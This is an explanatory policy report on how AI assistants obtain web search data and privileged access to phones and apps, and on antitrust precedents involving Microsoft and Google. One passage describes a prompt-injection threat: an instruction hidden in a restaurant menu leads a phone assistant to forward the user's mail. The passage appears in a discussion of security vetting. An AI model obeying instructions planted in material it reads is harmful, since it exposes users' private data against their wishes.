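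Outsiders have tried to work out whether they are getting a stored or a live copy. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a small project that tests such tools, had Gemini read the same YouTube address three times in March 2026. Two runs returned about 1,290 tokens and the third returned 1,570. The project suspects that the tool switched between a stored and a live copy, though a change to the page could also explain the difference. Dejan, a search marketing agency, reported that Gemini and AI Mode failed on pages that Google had not indexed. That conflicts with Google's description of the developer tool, but the consumer products may work differently, or Google may have added the live visit later.

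Microsoft's assistants have similarly relied on Bing's index. According to Microsoft, in October 2024 Copilot in the Edge browser could not answer questions about an open page that Bing had not indexed. Assistants that companies build in Copilot Studio can still search only public sites that Bing has indexed. Microsoft logs those search queries without customer identifiers and uses them to improve Bing.

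Website owners have some control over Microsoft's copies of their pages. Search Engine Journal reported in February 2026 that, under Bing's revised guidelines, the "NoArchive" tag keeps a page out of Copilot's answers and "NoCache" limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet.

Anyone can buy access to stored web pages from Exa or Firecrawl, so any advantage Google has would have to come from having more pages or newer copies. Gemini may also be able to read pages from sites that admit Googlebot but block other companies' crawlers, unless those sites have opted out through Google-Extended.

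### How Microsoft withdrew its search interface and sold a new one

For years, a company without an index could buy Bing's results through the Bing Search APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program request data from another). The results were ad-free and drawn from billions of links, and Neowin (2025) noted that even competing search engines such as DuckDuckGo had built on the APIs. On 12 May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would shut the service down on 11 August.

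Microsoft directed developers to Grounding with Bing Search, a much narrower product in which a language model processes and summarises Bing's results, so developers no longer got the raw list. According to the headline of PPC Land (2025), it cost between 40% and 483% more. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) cited reports that DuckDuckGo and similarly large customers would keep their access.

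Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing* now lists a price of $14 per 1,000 transactions and a limit of one million a day. The service works only inside certain Microsoft products. The *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) forbid customers to train models on the output, build a competing database or show advertising from anyone but Microsoft. Business customers may store output as part of their own work, but other customers may not store it at all, as the licensing consultancy SAMexpert pointed out.

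One clause bars customers from using Bing's output for a website that has blocked their own crawler in robots.txt, the kind of block described in the previous section. If a newspaper blocks an AI company, the company can't lawfully get around the block by buying Bing's output for the newspaper's site.

In The AI Economy's *Microsoft Rebuilt Search for a Customer That Can't Click*, a company representative said Microsoft dropped the old interface because it had designed it for people, not AI agents. But that reason doesn't explain why Microsoft shut it down before a full replacement was ready. Microsoft released Web IQ, which again gives developers the retrieved text, in June 2026, at first only to selected large customers. By November any Azure customer outside China could apply, according to Microsoft's *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises*. Small developers therefore had no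 comparable service from Microsoft for more than a year.

### What a buyer gives up

Web IQ is cheaper than Grounding with Bing and works with any company's model. It also sells some types of structured information that Google reserves for its own assistant, including details of 207.5 million places, weather forecasts, and government safety warnings in 65 countries. But Microsoft's terms in October 2026, shortly before the service opened more widely, are demanding. Microsoft reviews each application that will use the service and can refuse any at its discretion. Customers may not store the content, train on it or use the service to build a substitute. If a law entitles news publishers to payment, the customer has to pay.

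Customers must also report which results their application used and which citations users acted on, within 15 minutes of receiving the results, unless Microsoft grants a waiver. These reports are a form of click data, which helped rankings most on rare queries in the Cliqz experiment. A company that rents Web IQ can still keep its own copy of its users' clicks, but each question it sends helps improve Microsoft's ranking, and Microsoft collects such reports from all its customers.

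Google Cloud also requires customers to show any results from other search engines separately from the answer grounded in Google Search, so an assistant may not blend Google's results with Brave's in one paragraph. Microsoft, by contrast, lets Web IQ customers include material from other sources in the same summary.

In July 2026 Google began offering an outside index as an alternative for grounding Gemini. The index belongs to Parallel Web Systems, a company founded by Parag Agrawal that built it for AI agents. In *Expanding Choice in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Shi (2026), a Google product manager, announced that customers could store Parallel's results permanently and pass them to other companies' language models, and presented this freedom as a key difference. Google's cloud can evidently support such uses, so the tighter limits on Google Search results reflect a choice about Google's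 own index.

Google Cloud's *Grounding with Parallel Web Search* sets a default limit of 200 prompts a minute, or 288,000 a day. By default, Parallel can return up to 30,000 characters from each page, while the excerpts that RESONEO saw in ChatGPT were about 200 characters long.

| Service | List price per 1,000 calls | Coverage, according to the seller | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search grounding | Charged per search query | Google Search | Gemini only; one million queries a day |
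| Parallel through Google Cloud | Parallel's fee plus Google's fees | Billions of pages | 200 prompts a minute by default |
| Grounding with Bing | $14 | Billions of pages | Certain Microsoft products only; one million a day |
| Web IQ | $7 for a web search; $1 to read a page | Bing's index, 100+ languages and markets | Approval for each application; no storing; click reports |

At these prices, renting suits small companies much better than large ones. The $10 million that Perplexity spent on building its index would pay for about 1.4 billion Web IQ searches at $7 per 1,000, enough to last a start-up with a million searches a month 119 years. Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025. If a quarter of them needed one search each, the list price would come to $2.1 million a day, and $10 million would last about five days. Large customers can negotiate discounts,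 and running an index also costs money, but the difference helps explain why OpenAI has its own index and uses it for the questions that index can answer well.

### Scraping a competitor's results

A company can also get Google's results without a contract with Google. Scraping firms, including those that supply ChatGPT, send automated searches to Google, copy the results pages and sell the contents. A buyer gets Google's ranking without having to show Google's search suggestions or use Gemini, but may lose access if Google finds a better way to block the scrapers. Microsoft advertises Web IQ as free of such scraping.

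Two lawsuits threaten this trade. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in a federal court in New York. Reddit accused them of bypassing Google's defences to take Reddit posts from Google's results pages. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and alleged that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity within hours. Google sued SerpApi in California that December, alleging that the firm evades a system Google built to block automated searches.

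Both cases rely on a US copyright law that bans breaking technical locks on protected works. The law was written with things like copy protection on films in mind, and a search results page consists largely of other people's text, so it is not obvious that the law covers Google's defences against scraping. Seven months after Google sued, RESONEO was still finding scraped Google results in ChatGPT.

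A final win for Google would remove the cheapest way for a rival to use its ranking. This would matter less to companies that qualify to license Google's search results under the US court's order. Reddit, by contrast, wants to control who uses its posts, and has licensed them to some AI companies, including Google. If Reddit wins, those licences become more valuable, and an assistant without one may lose all access to the posts.

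### Independent indexes and shared crawls

Brave, the independent engine behind Claude's web search, built its index in about two years. Parallel claims an index of billions of pages, and Google and Perplexity each claim hundreds of billions. These counts are hard to compare because companies differ in how they treat duplicates and pages they know only by address. Exa publishes its rule for when it refreshes a page, which is more useful to developers than a page count, but developers can't tell from it how old a typical copy is.

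Common Crawl, a free public collection of about 3 billion pages, publishes new crawls roughly monthly, so it is good for training AI models but of little use for same-day information such as cancellations. In 2022 a group of European research institutes and computing centres began work on an Open Web Index with EU funding, so that search engines and AI developers could share the cost of crawling. People don't search a shared crawl directly, however, so it doesn't generate the click data that search engines use to learn how to rank results.

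Developers can also crawl the web themselves, though the ready-made tools are meant for single websites. Cloudflare sells one that collects at most 100,000 pages per job. Matching even Common Crawl's 3 billion pages would take at least 30,000 full jobs, and the developer would then have to rank the pages and revisit them.

Neutral comparisons of these suppliers are scarce. Microsoft tested Web IQ against competitors on about 3,000 queries from its own traffic and found that Web IQ gave better material with fewer tokens, but such a test is likely to favour the seller. The terms for Web IQ also forbid customers from using its content to evaluate a language model, which, read literally, rules out some of the most useful independent tests. Microsoft evidently tolerates some testing, since it gives customers software to measure how Web IQ performs in their own products.

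Microsoft's figures give a hint of real competition among suppliers. In June it reported that 95% of Web IQ's responses took less than about 164 milliseconds, nearly 2.5 times as fast as the next best service. In November the figure was 154 milliseconds, twice as fast as the next best. If the tests were comparable, the next best service had cut its time from about 400 milliseconds to about 310 in five months.

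### Which gaps the market leaves

A company can now build a capable assistant, such as Claude, without owning a search index. For questions with stable answers, several search suppliers probably have the right page, and a strong model can make up for a mediocre ranking by searching again. An assistant therefore probably does not need its own copy of the web to answer these questions.

They are more convincing for fresh and rare questions. OpenAI already had an index, and Microsoft names ChatGPT as a Web IQ customer, yet on paid accounts OpenAI took almost all its results for fast-changing questions from Google. This is better evidence than any seller's benchmark, because OpenAI was spending its own money and risking a dispute with Google. It doesn't show whether Google's advantage came from more frequent crawling, better ranking or direct data feeds. For flights, an airline feed might remove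 that advantage without any index.

Suppliers are also less independent than they appear where they depend on the same permissions. Brave skips pages that Googlebot may not crawl, and when a website blocks a smaller crawler, it affects every assistant that rents from that crawler's operator. Buyers also remain exposed to changes in terms. Customers lost the Bing Search APIs through no fault of their own and had three months to replace a part of their product that had worked for years.

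## Assistants with privileged access to phones, messages and apps

To rebook a traveller's cancelled flight, an assistant needs to read the traveller's mail and operate other apps, as well as have good search results. On a phone, the operating system controls that access, and almost all phones in Europe run either Google's Android or Apple's iOS.

The European Commission examined Android in the first half of 2026. On 16 July, the same day as its order on search data, it adopted a decision under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". Article 6(7) entitles other developers to use the same operating-system features as a gatekeeper's own services, free of charge. The proceedings took just under six months and included many meetings between the Commission's technical experts and Google's engineers, so the result can serve as a technical inspection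 of what Gemini can do on a phone that its rivals can't. Proceedings of this kind don't establish whether a company has complied with the law and can't end in a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### The eleven features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts 11 Android features into four groups: ways to call up an assistant (invocation), information about what the user is doing (context), the ability to act in other apps (actions), and computing resources. The third column below describes the position of an assistant that users install themselves, and the last shows where Google may require a rival to be certified first.

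| Group | Feature | Before the decision | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Reserved for Google services | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword, such as "Hey Google" | Reserved for Google's hotwords | No |
| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Only for the default assistant | Yes |
| Context | Suggestions based on what the user is doing | Google's own, such as Magic Cue | Yes |
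| Context | Live data from microphone, camera and screen | Better access for Google | No |
| Actions | Functions that apps offer to assistants | Reserved for Google's assistants | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Reserved for Google's services | Yes |
| Actions | Control of phone settings | Better access for Google | Yes |
| Resources | Google's AI models on the phone | Open, but with no guarantee of equal performance | No |
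| Resources | Running a rival's own model on the phone | Better conditions for Google's models | No |
| Resources | Working in the background | Better conditions for Google's apps | No |

Google's lead was clearest in invocation and actions, and weaker in resources. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), which was based on the Commission's April draft, described the service that runs Google's on-device models as reserved for Google. According to the Commission's July account, outside developers could already call those models but had no guarantee of equal performance.

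Google's barrier applied to assistants that users choose and install themselves, but phone makers can vet other companies' assistants and build them more deeply into the devices they sell.

### Ordering a meal

Suppose someone tells a phone across the kitchen, whose screen is off, to order their usual from the Thai restaurant.

A phone's digital signal processor, a small low-power chip, listens for a hotword while the rest of the phone sleeps. Only Google's hotwords could run on that chip, so "Hey Google" would wake Gemini, but to use a rival assistant the user would have to pick up the phone and open the app.

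To order "the usual" from a delivery app, an assistant has to identify the dish. Android apps can place data in a central store on the phone through a system called AppSearch, which an assistant can search without asking each app separately. If the delivery app keeps past orders there, Gemini can find the dish when it is the default assistant. AppSearch access comes with that role, which only one assistant can hold at a time. A rival could read the store only if the user replaced Gemini as the default. Otherwise, it would have to ask the user which dish to order.

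Placing the order is the hardest part for a rival assistant, because Android has two methods for it and Google reserved both for its own assistants. With App Functions, the delivery app's developer can offer the assistant a ready-made command. With Computer Control, the assistant opens the app in a separate virtual window and picks the dish and fills in the address as a person would, while the cook uses the phone for something else. A rival could recommend a dish, but the cook would have to open the delivery app and order it.

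Google must open all of these steps to rivals in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The cook could then wake a rival assistant by voice and let it read past orders without making it the default. The assistant could also place the order in the background. When Google gives Gemini a new ability within one of the 11 features, it must offer that ability to rivals at the same time. These obligations also cover Android phones from other manufacturers.

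Google has an extra year, until 1 August 2028 and the release of Android 19, to let several assistants listen for their own hotwords at once. During that year, someone who uses Gemini for some tasks and a rival for others may be able to wake only one of them by voice.

### How much the access is worth

The Commission established which features Gemini could use and its rivals couldn't, but it didn't measure how much better this made Gemini's service. An assistant with access to an app may still use it badly. In June, Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) quoted a review by the technology site Ars Technica that found Gemini bad at operating apps.

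Scott Morton argues that a rival without these features is unlikely to succeed. Most people carry one phone, so a rival shut out of it would also lose the interactions that drive the data feedback loop. But Google counts tens of millions of daily Android users for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, which lack this access. Those people probably use them mainly to ask questions, which requires little access to the operating system. The lack of access should matter more if people come to expect assistants to book and buy things.

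From August 2027, researchers could measure the difference by giving Gemini and a rival the same hundred tasks on the same phone before and after the change, or by comparing phones in the EU with phones elsewhere.

### Mail, photos and search history

Gemini can also use personal data that Google holds on its own servers. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Google Photos, Search history and YouTube history. Gemini could already retrieve information from these apps, but the new feature lets it reason across them and offer its own suggestions (Fortune, 2026).

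Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a van owner who needed details of the vehicle. Gemini read the seven-digit number from a picture in Photos and searched Gmail to identify the van's exact version. Google presents the location of the data as a privacy benefit, since the user's information is already with Google and doesn't have to go to another company. A rival can't copy this advantage of integration by building a better model.

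Personal Intelligence is off by default. Users can turn it on or off and choose which apps to connect. At launch it was available to paying subscribers in the United States. Google said that Gemini would not train directly on the connected data, according to Engadget's *Gemini can now pull context the rest of your Google apps*. The company also warned of "over-personalization", in which Gemini draws links between unrelated things.

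The feature has since spread to Search. On 23 November, Stein (2026) announced in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* that users could also connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode.

In October Google updated its privacy policy to clarify that it could use information people share through Personal Intelligence to personalise advertising as well as to improve answers. Google doesn't use the content of Gmail, Drive and Photos for targeted ads by default, but it may do so if users connect them to certain Google services, according to Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*. Users can disconnect the apps, though data already saved may remain in their Search Services History.

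Gmail lets outside apps read a user's inbox with permission, so that ability alone isn't privileged access. The July decision will widen outside access on Android phones in the EU. It requires that rival assistants be able to work with Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Google Photos and Search history aren't on that list, so a rival may still be unable to find the van's number in 2027.

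### Who should vet a rival assistant

On the day of the decision, Google argued in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that phone makers already vet the assistants that get deep access, and that the ruling would give outside apps powerful permissions without these privacy and security checks.

Writing for Google's Android security team, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) made the case in more detail in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. An app that a user downloads normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can reach on the phone. An assistant with screen automation reaches far outside its sandbox. An attacker could also hijack a legitimate assistant through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the assistant reads. In the meal example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a restaurant's menu to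 forward the cook's mail.

The Commission's answer relies on user consent and certification. Users decide which assistants may use each feature, and EU privacy and security law continues to apply. For the five features marked "Yes" in the table, Google may also require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must start taking applications. It must decide on each application within four weeks. Independent certifiers can also approve an assistant.

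Kleidermacher and Liderman call this progress but see three gaps. Google can't require certification for access to live microphone, camera and screen data, which would be most useful to spyware. Users can bypass certification, and scammers are good at persuading them to do so. An outside certifier could approve an assistant that neither Google nor the phone maker has reviewed.

The first gap looks the most serious, since a consent screen is weak protection against a well-designed fraud. But the Commission requires the same conditions for user consent and awareness that apply to Google, so the decision does not permit the "hidden" recording that Google warns of. The prompt-injection argument supports Google less than it seems to, because Gemini reads the same menus. It is a reason to test every assistant, including Google's.

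Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the decision from the other side, for giving Google too much control. The five features that need certification are the ones that would help a rival most, and Google will help judge its own competitors. One permitted condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but no simple test can show whether an assistant meets it. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. The Commission held in an earlier decision on Apple that a gatekeeper may not choose which developers benefit.

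Wolters Kluwer also notes that the public will get less information. The April draft required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports. The final text requires them only for the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

Apple (2026) told the Commission in May that people can't keep track of permissions across many apps, so consent screens can't be relied on so heavily. It proposed that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry out the ones it considered safe. This would block some attacks, but rivals could do only what the platform owner's agent allowed, so the unequal access might return in another form.

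Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part, in Case T-639/26, according to Digital Policy Alert. Such an action doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so the 2027 deadlines stand unless the court intervenes.

### WhatsApp, X and Amazon

Owners of messaging services, social networks and shops control similar access. Three disputes over this access were unsettled in spring 2026, and later rulings may have changed the positions described here.

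Meta owns both WhatsApp and Meta AI, which it built into the messaging app. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to exclude, from 15 January 2026, companies whose main product is a general AI chatbot. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that ChatGPT and Copilot would leave WhatsApp. Meta argued that it had designed the interface for businesses and that chatbots strained its systems.

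In December 2025 the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February 2026 told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures too. In March Meta offered to allow rival chatbots on WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months for a fee. Economists would call this a move from refusing supply to raising rivals' costs. Meta AI pays no outside company to be there, so a high enough fee could work much like the ban.

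X and the AI company xAI merged in March 2025, and xAI trains its Grok models on public X posts. In June 2025 X changed its developer agreement to forbid outside developers from training foundation models on its content. xAI can therefore train on posts that other AI companies cannot, which closely fits the definition of privileged access. How much the posts improve Grok is unknown. In April 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

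Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop from a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its automated visits as ordinary browsing and entered accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity answered that the customer's permission was enough. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon, and an appeals court paused the order later that month.

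Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it benefits if outside ones are kept out, whether or not its security concerns are valid. The case also bears on the Thai meal, because the Commission's decision binds Google but not the delivery company. App Functions work only for tasks that an app's developer has chosen to offer, and a company could object to screen automation on the same grounds as Amazon.

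### Apple and Gemini

Apple controls iOS, as Google controls Android, but it is buying the model for its assistant from Google. The two companies announced in January 2026 that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. Apple will reportedly pay about $1 billion a year. Scott Morton warns against reading much into that figure, since Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year under their search deal and could adjust one payment to offset the other.

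According to Scott Morton, under the arrangement Apple will ground answers in its own World Knowledge database instead of Google Search, and says it will discard the personal data after use. If so, Google gains income and influence on iPhones but no new search or personal data. Scott Morton's concern is that if the contract makes it harder for other AI companies to reach iPhone users while Android favours Gemini, rivals will struggle on both kinds of phone. The paper calls for an investigation because few details of the contract are public.

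The DMA applies to iOS too. Scott Morton reads it as requiring Apple to let competing assistants use any iPhone feature that Siri uses, whichever company's model Siri runs on. Apple announced in June that it would delay the new Siri in the EU because of the law. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) pointed out that Google had done the opposite, launching Gemini's Android integration first and dealing with regulators afterwards. As of July, European Android users could have a privileged assistant, and rival assistants were due to get equal access a year later, while European iPhone users were still waiting for both the new Siri and rivals with equal access.

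## Earlier antitrust cases on integrated firms and what their remedies did

The dispute over assistants on Android has a precedent in Windows. In the 1990s Microsoft's operating system ran most personal computers, and the company worked to keep another firm's web browser off them. Since then, US and EU authorities have acted against several companies that owned one layer of a computing system and competed on the next. Most of their remedies have been behavioural, meaning they set rules for how a company acts. A structural remedy changes what the company owns, usually by splitting it up.

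### Microsoft and the browser

Developers wrote applications for Windows, so people bought Windows to run them. Netscape's Navigator browser threatened this advantage because developers could write programs that ran inside it on any computer. Lawyers call software that sits between the operating system and applications middleware. If enough applications had moved into the browser, buyers could have chosen an operating system on price and quality alone.

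Microsoft's licences forbade PC makers to remove the icon for its own browser, Internet Explorer, or to change what customers saw when they first switched on a computer. PC makers could add Netscape's rival browser, Navigator, but many feared that two browser icons would confuse beginners and lead to costly support calls. The Department of Justice and a group of states sued in May 1998. Two years later a judge ordered Microsoft to split into an operating system company and an applications company.

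The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Microsoft's appeal, *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), sets out how to tell illegal conduct by a monopolist from hard competition. The plaintiff must first prove that the conduct harms competition, not just one competitor. The monopolist can then offer a justification, such as greater efficiency or a better product, which the plaintiff can try to rebut. If the rebuttal fails, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

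Almost all the licence restrictions failed this test. The judges thought Microsoft's argument that it was only exercising its copyright was close to frivolous. But they let Microsoft forbid PC makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop at start-up, because replacing it would drastically alter a copyrighted work. Google's security argument for vetting rival assistants is the same general kind of justification, so a US court would want evidence for it and would then weigh it against the harm of excluding those assistants.

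The appeals judges agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up order. They had overturned some of the findings behind the order, and the trial judge had refused to hold a hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters.

Microsoft then settled, without admitting wrongdoing, on the terms in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002). PC makers became free to promote rival middleware. Microsoft had to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange data with servers, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A technical committee of three experts could read Microsoft's source code and question its staff. In the appeals court's 2004 opinion, Chief Judge Ginsburg recalled that the court had asked for a remedy "tailored to fit the wrong". The court upheld the settlement,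 although Massachusetts wanted tougher terms.

The protocol duty was the most troublesome part of the decree. Outside engineers need accurate documentation to build a compatible server, and Microsoft's was so poor that the company had to rewrite it. According to the Department of Justice, one amendment required Microsoft to keep Robert Muglia, a senior vice-president, in charge of the rewriting. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) records that the court first changed the decree in September 2006. Much of the decree expired in November 2007, but the protocol duty lasted until May 2011.

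### The European order to Microsoft

The European case also concerned Windows, but the neighbouring market was work group servers, which offices use to manage files, printers and user accounts. Sun Microsystems, a server maker, complained in 1998 that Microsoft was withholding the information Sun's servers needed to work smoothly with Windows PCs. In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to disclose that information. It also ordered Microsoft to sell a version of Windows without its media player.

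The EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld most of the decision in September 2007. It accepted that a dominant company must license information if rivals cannot do without it, the refusal to license threatens to eliminate effective competition and holds back products that customers want, and the company has no objective justification for refusing.

The version of Windows without a media player failed almost completely. Microsoft charged the same price for it as for the full version, so PC makers had no reason to choose it. Distributors and retailers ordered fewer than 2,000 copies.

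The disclosure order had more effect, but only after further penalties. The Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million in 2006 because the documentation was incomplete, and €899 million in 2008 because Microsoft had charged too much for it. A court later cut the second fine to €860 million. In October 2007 Microsoft agreed to supply the documentation for a single payment of €10,000. Two months later the developers of Samba, free software that lets other servers work with Windows PCs, obtained it on those terms. They used it to build a free replacement for Microsoft's system for managing user accounts, which they released in December 2012, more than eight years after the Commission's order.

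### Google's purchase of ITA

ITA Software owned QPX, a program that searches airlines' fares, schedules and available seats. Kayak, Orbitz and Microsoft's Bing used it to answer flight searches. In July 2010 Google, which was planning its own flight search service, agreed to buy ITA for $700 million. The purchase would make Google a supplier to its competitors.

The Department of Justice sued over Google's purchase of ITA in April 2011 and settled the same day, before Google had done anything to the flight websites that used ITA's QPX software. US merger law bars deals that may substantially lessen competition, so the department did not have to prove a monopoly or past misconduct. For five years, the settlement required Google to license QPX to flight websites on commercially reasonable terms, keep improving it, and offer them a faster product that ITA was developing. An arbitrator could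 settle disputes over fees.

The decree also created an internal firewall. Google could learn about Kayak's business and customers from the queries Kayak sent to QPX, and the firewall limited which Google employees could see that information and what they could use it for. A similar firewall could keep the click reports that Web IQ customers send to Microsoft away from the staff who build Copilot.

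Flight websites kept their supply from ITA, and the department took no public enforcement action during the five years. Supervision was fairly easy because ITA already had customers, contracts and prices that an arbitrator could use for comparison. An arbitrator would have no such comparisons for an order to supply a company's complete web index.

But the protection was temporary. A year after the decree expired in October 2016, Google announced that it would close QPX Express, the version for small developers. The decree also didn't cover where Google placed its own flight results in Search, which was the subject of a later European case.

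### Google Shopping

In Google Shopping, the layer was general web search and the neighbouring market was price comparison. The European Commission found in June 2017 that Google had put its own comparison service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the results, while its algorithms pushed rivals down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page. After certain demotions, traffic from Google to some rivals fell by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

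The Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. It found Google's conduct illegal in context, partly because rivals depended on visitors from Google and could not effectively replace them, but it did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own products. The court also rejected Google's argument that the Commission had to apply the strict test for refusal to supply. It reasoned that rivals already had access to the results page and were complaining about how Google treated them there.

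The Commission ordered equal treatment and left the method to Google, which let rival comparison services bid against its own for places in the box. If a comparison site earns 30 cents from a shop for each click, competition could push its bid close to 30 cents, so most of its profit would go to Google. When Google's own service makes the same bid, the money stays within the company. Google therefore had to run its comparison service as a separate unit that paid for its places out of its own income.

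Google and its competitors still disagree about whether the Shopping remedy ended the abuse. In June 2026 Google told a tribunal that it had, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. Private claims have had a clearer result, although damages can compensate companies for lost visitors without restoring the traffic. Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reported that comparison firms from Germany to Sweden had won hundreds of millions of euros. In November 2025 a Berlin court awarded about €465 million to one of them, Idealo.

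### The July 2026 decision on Google Search

The DMA bars gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. Unlike in the Shopping case, the Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm to competition. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (23 July 2026) found that Google Search favoured Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games, as well as Google Maps.

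The EU's finding against Google rests on three conditions, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). Google offers a service distinct from web search within or beside the results, other companies' similar services also appear there, and Google treats its own better. A unit for filtering and comparing flights counts as distinct because it does more than find web pages. Google's solitaire game counts because Google wrote it. The sports results count partly because Google licenses most of the data from particular suppliers instead of gathering it from the whole web.

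The fine was €460 million, which Rijo puts at 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, or about eleven hours of sales. The European Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or risk periodic payments of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The €890 million total includes a €430 million fine over the Google Play app store. The Commission said changes Google was testing for shopping, hotels and flights were substantial progress.

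The finding does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. The Commission only noted that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them, and said that talks would continue. The European Publishers Council's *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026) goes further than the Commission did by presenting this as confirmation that the principles will apply to AI answers.

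The conditions fit some AI answers better than others. If an AI Overview about cancelled flights summarises airport web pages, Google can argue that it is another form of web search. If the Overview draws on a licensed flight feed and lets the user compare replacement flights, it looks much more like the services in the decision. The Commission hasn't ruled on either kind of answer.

### When a company must supply a competitor

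None of these cases gives every competitor a right to a dominant company's data. Four rulings suggest how courts would respond if an AI company with no index asked for Google's entire index and Google refused.

The US case most favourable to the AI company is Aspen Skiing (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. The smaller company's share of skiers fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales it previously wanted without a good business reason.

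The comparison with Aspen is weak for Google, which has not publicly supplied an AI company with its whole index and then withdrawn it. Microsoft's closure of the Bing Search APIs looks more like Aspen, since Microsoft ended a service that customers had used for years. But the law on monopolies doesn't apply to a company with Bing's small share of search.

In Trinko (2004) the Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to deal with rivals to Verizon, a telephone company that had given rivals poor access to its network. Verizon sold that access only because a telecommunications law required it. The court placed its earlier Aspen Skiing decision "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices.

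Under Trinko, a request for Google's raw index would probably fail. OpenAI's request for search results to ground ChatGPT's answers would be somewhat stronger, because Google agreed to supply them to Meta, which also has its own model. Still, one contract with a rival doesn't oblige a company to sign another, and a court would ask whether Google gave up profitable sales to weaken OpenAI.

The traditional EU test for refusals to supply comes from Bronner (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a large competitor's home delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is illegal only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. The network was not indispensable merely because a second one would be unprofitable for a newspaper with a small circulation.

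Brave and Perplexity have built their own indexes, so a court would probably not find Google's indispensable. Click data is more likely to qualify as indispensable, because even Bing collects it far more slowly than Google. Even then, OpenAI would struggle to show that a refusal to share it threatened to eliminate ChatGPT, which is far more popular than Gemini was when Google turned OpenAI down.

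In February 2025, the Court of Justice relaxed the test for platforms that their owners have opened to others. Google had refused to make an Italian electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that the refusal could be unlawful even if the app could survive without Android Auto, as long as access would make the app more attractive to users. Google could refuse if access would endanger security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop what was needed within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate fee.

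This helps an assistant that wants to work with Android more than one that wants a web index, because Google built Android for other companies' apps and the index for its own search engine. No court has decided whether Google opened the index when it began selling grounding. An AI company could argue that it did, though Google would answer that it opened the index only to customers using Gemini.

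An AI company therefore has a better chance of getting data when a statute requires sharing or when sharing is ordered to remedy a proven violation. The DMA requires sharing whether or not the data is indispensable. A US court ordered Google to share search data as a remedy for its illegal contracts, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove an illegal refusal to supply.

### How long the cases took

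| Case | First step | Remedy | Latest court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US | Lawsuit, May 1998 | November 2002 | June 2004 |
| Microsoft, EU | Complaint, December 1998 | March 2004 | September 2007, on the main decision |
| Google and ITA | Merger deal, July 2010 | April 2011 | No appeal |
| Google Shopping | Investigation, November 2010 | June 2017 | September 2024 |
| Google Android | Investigation, April 2015 | July 2018 | July 2026 |
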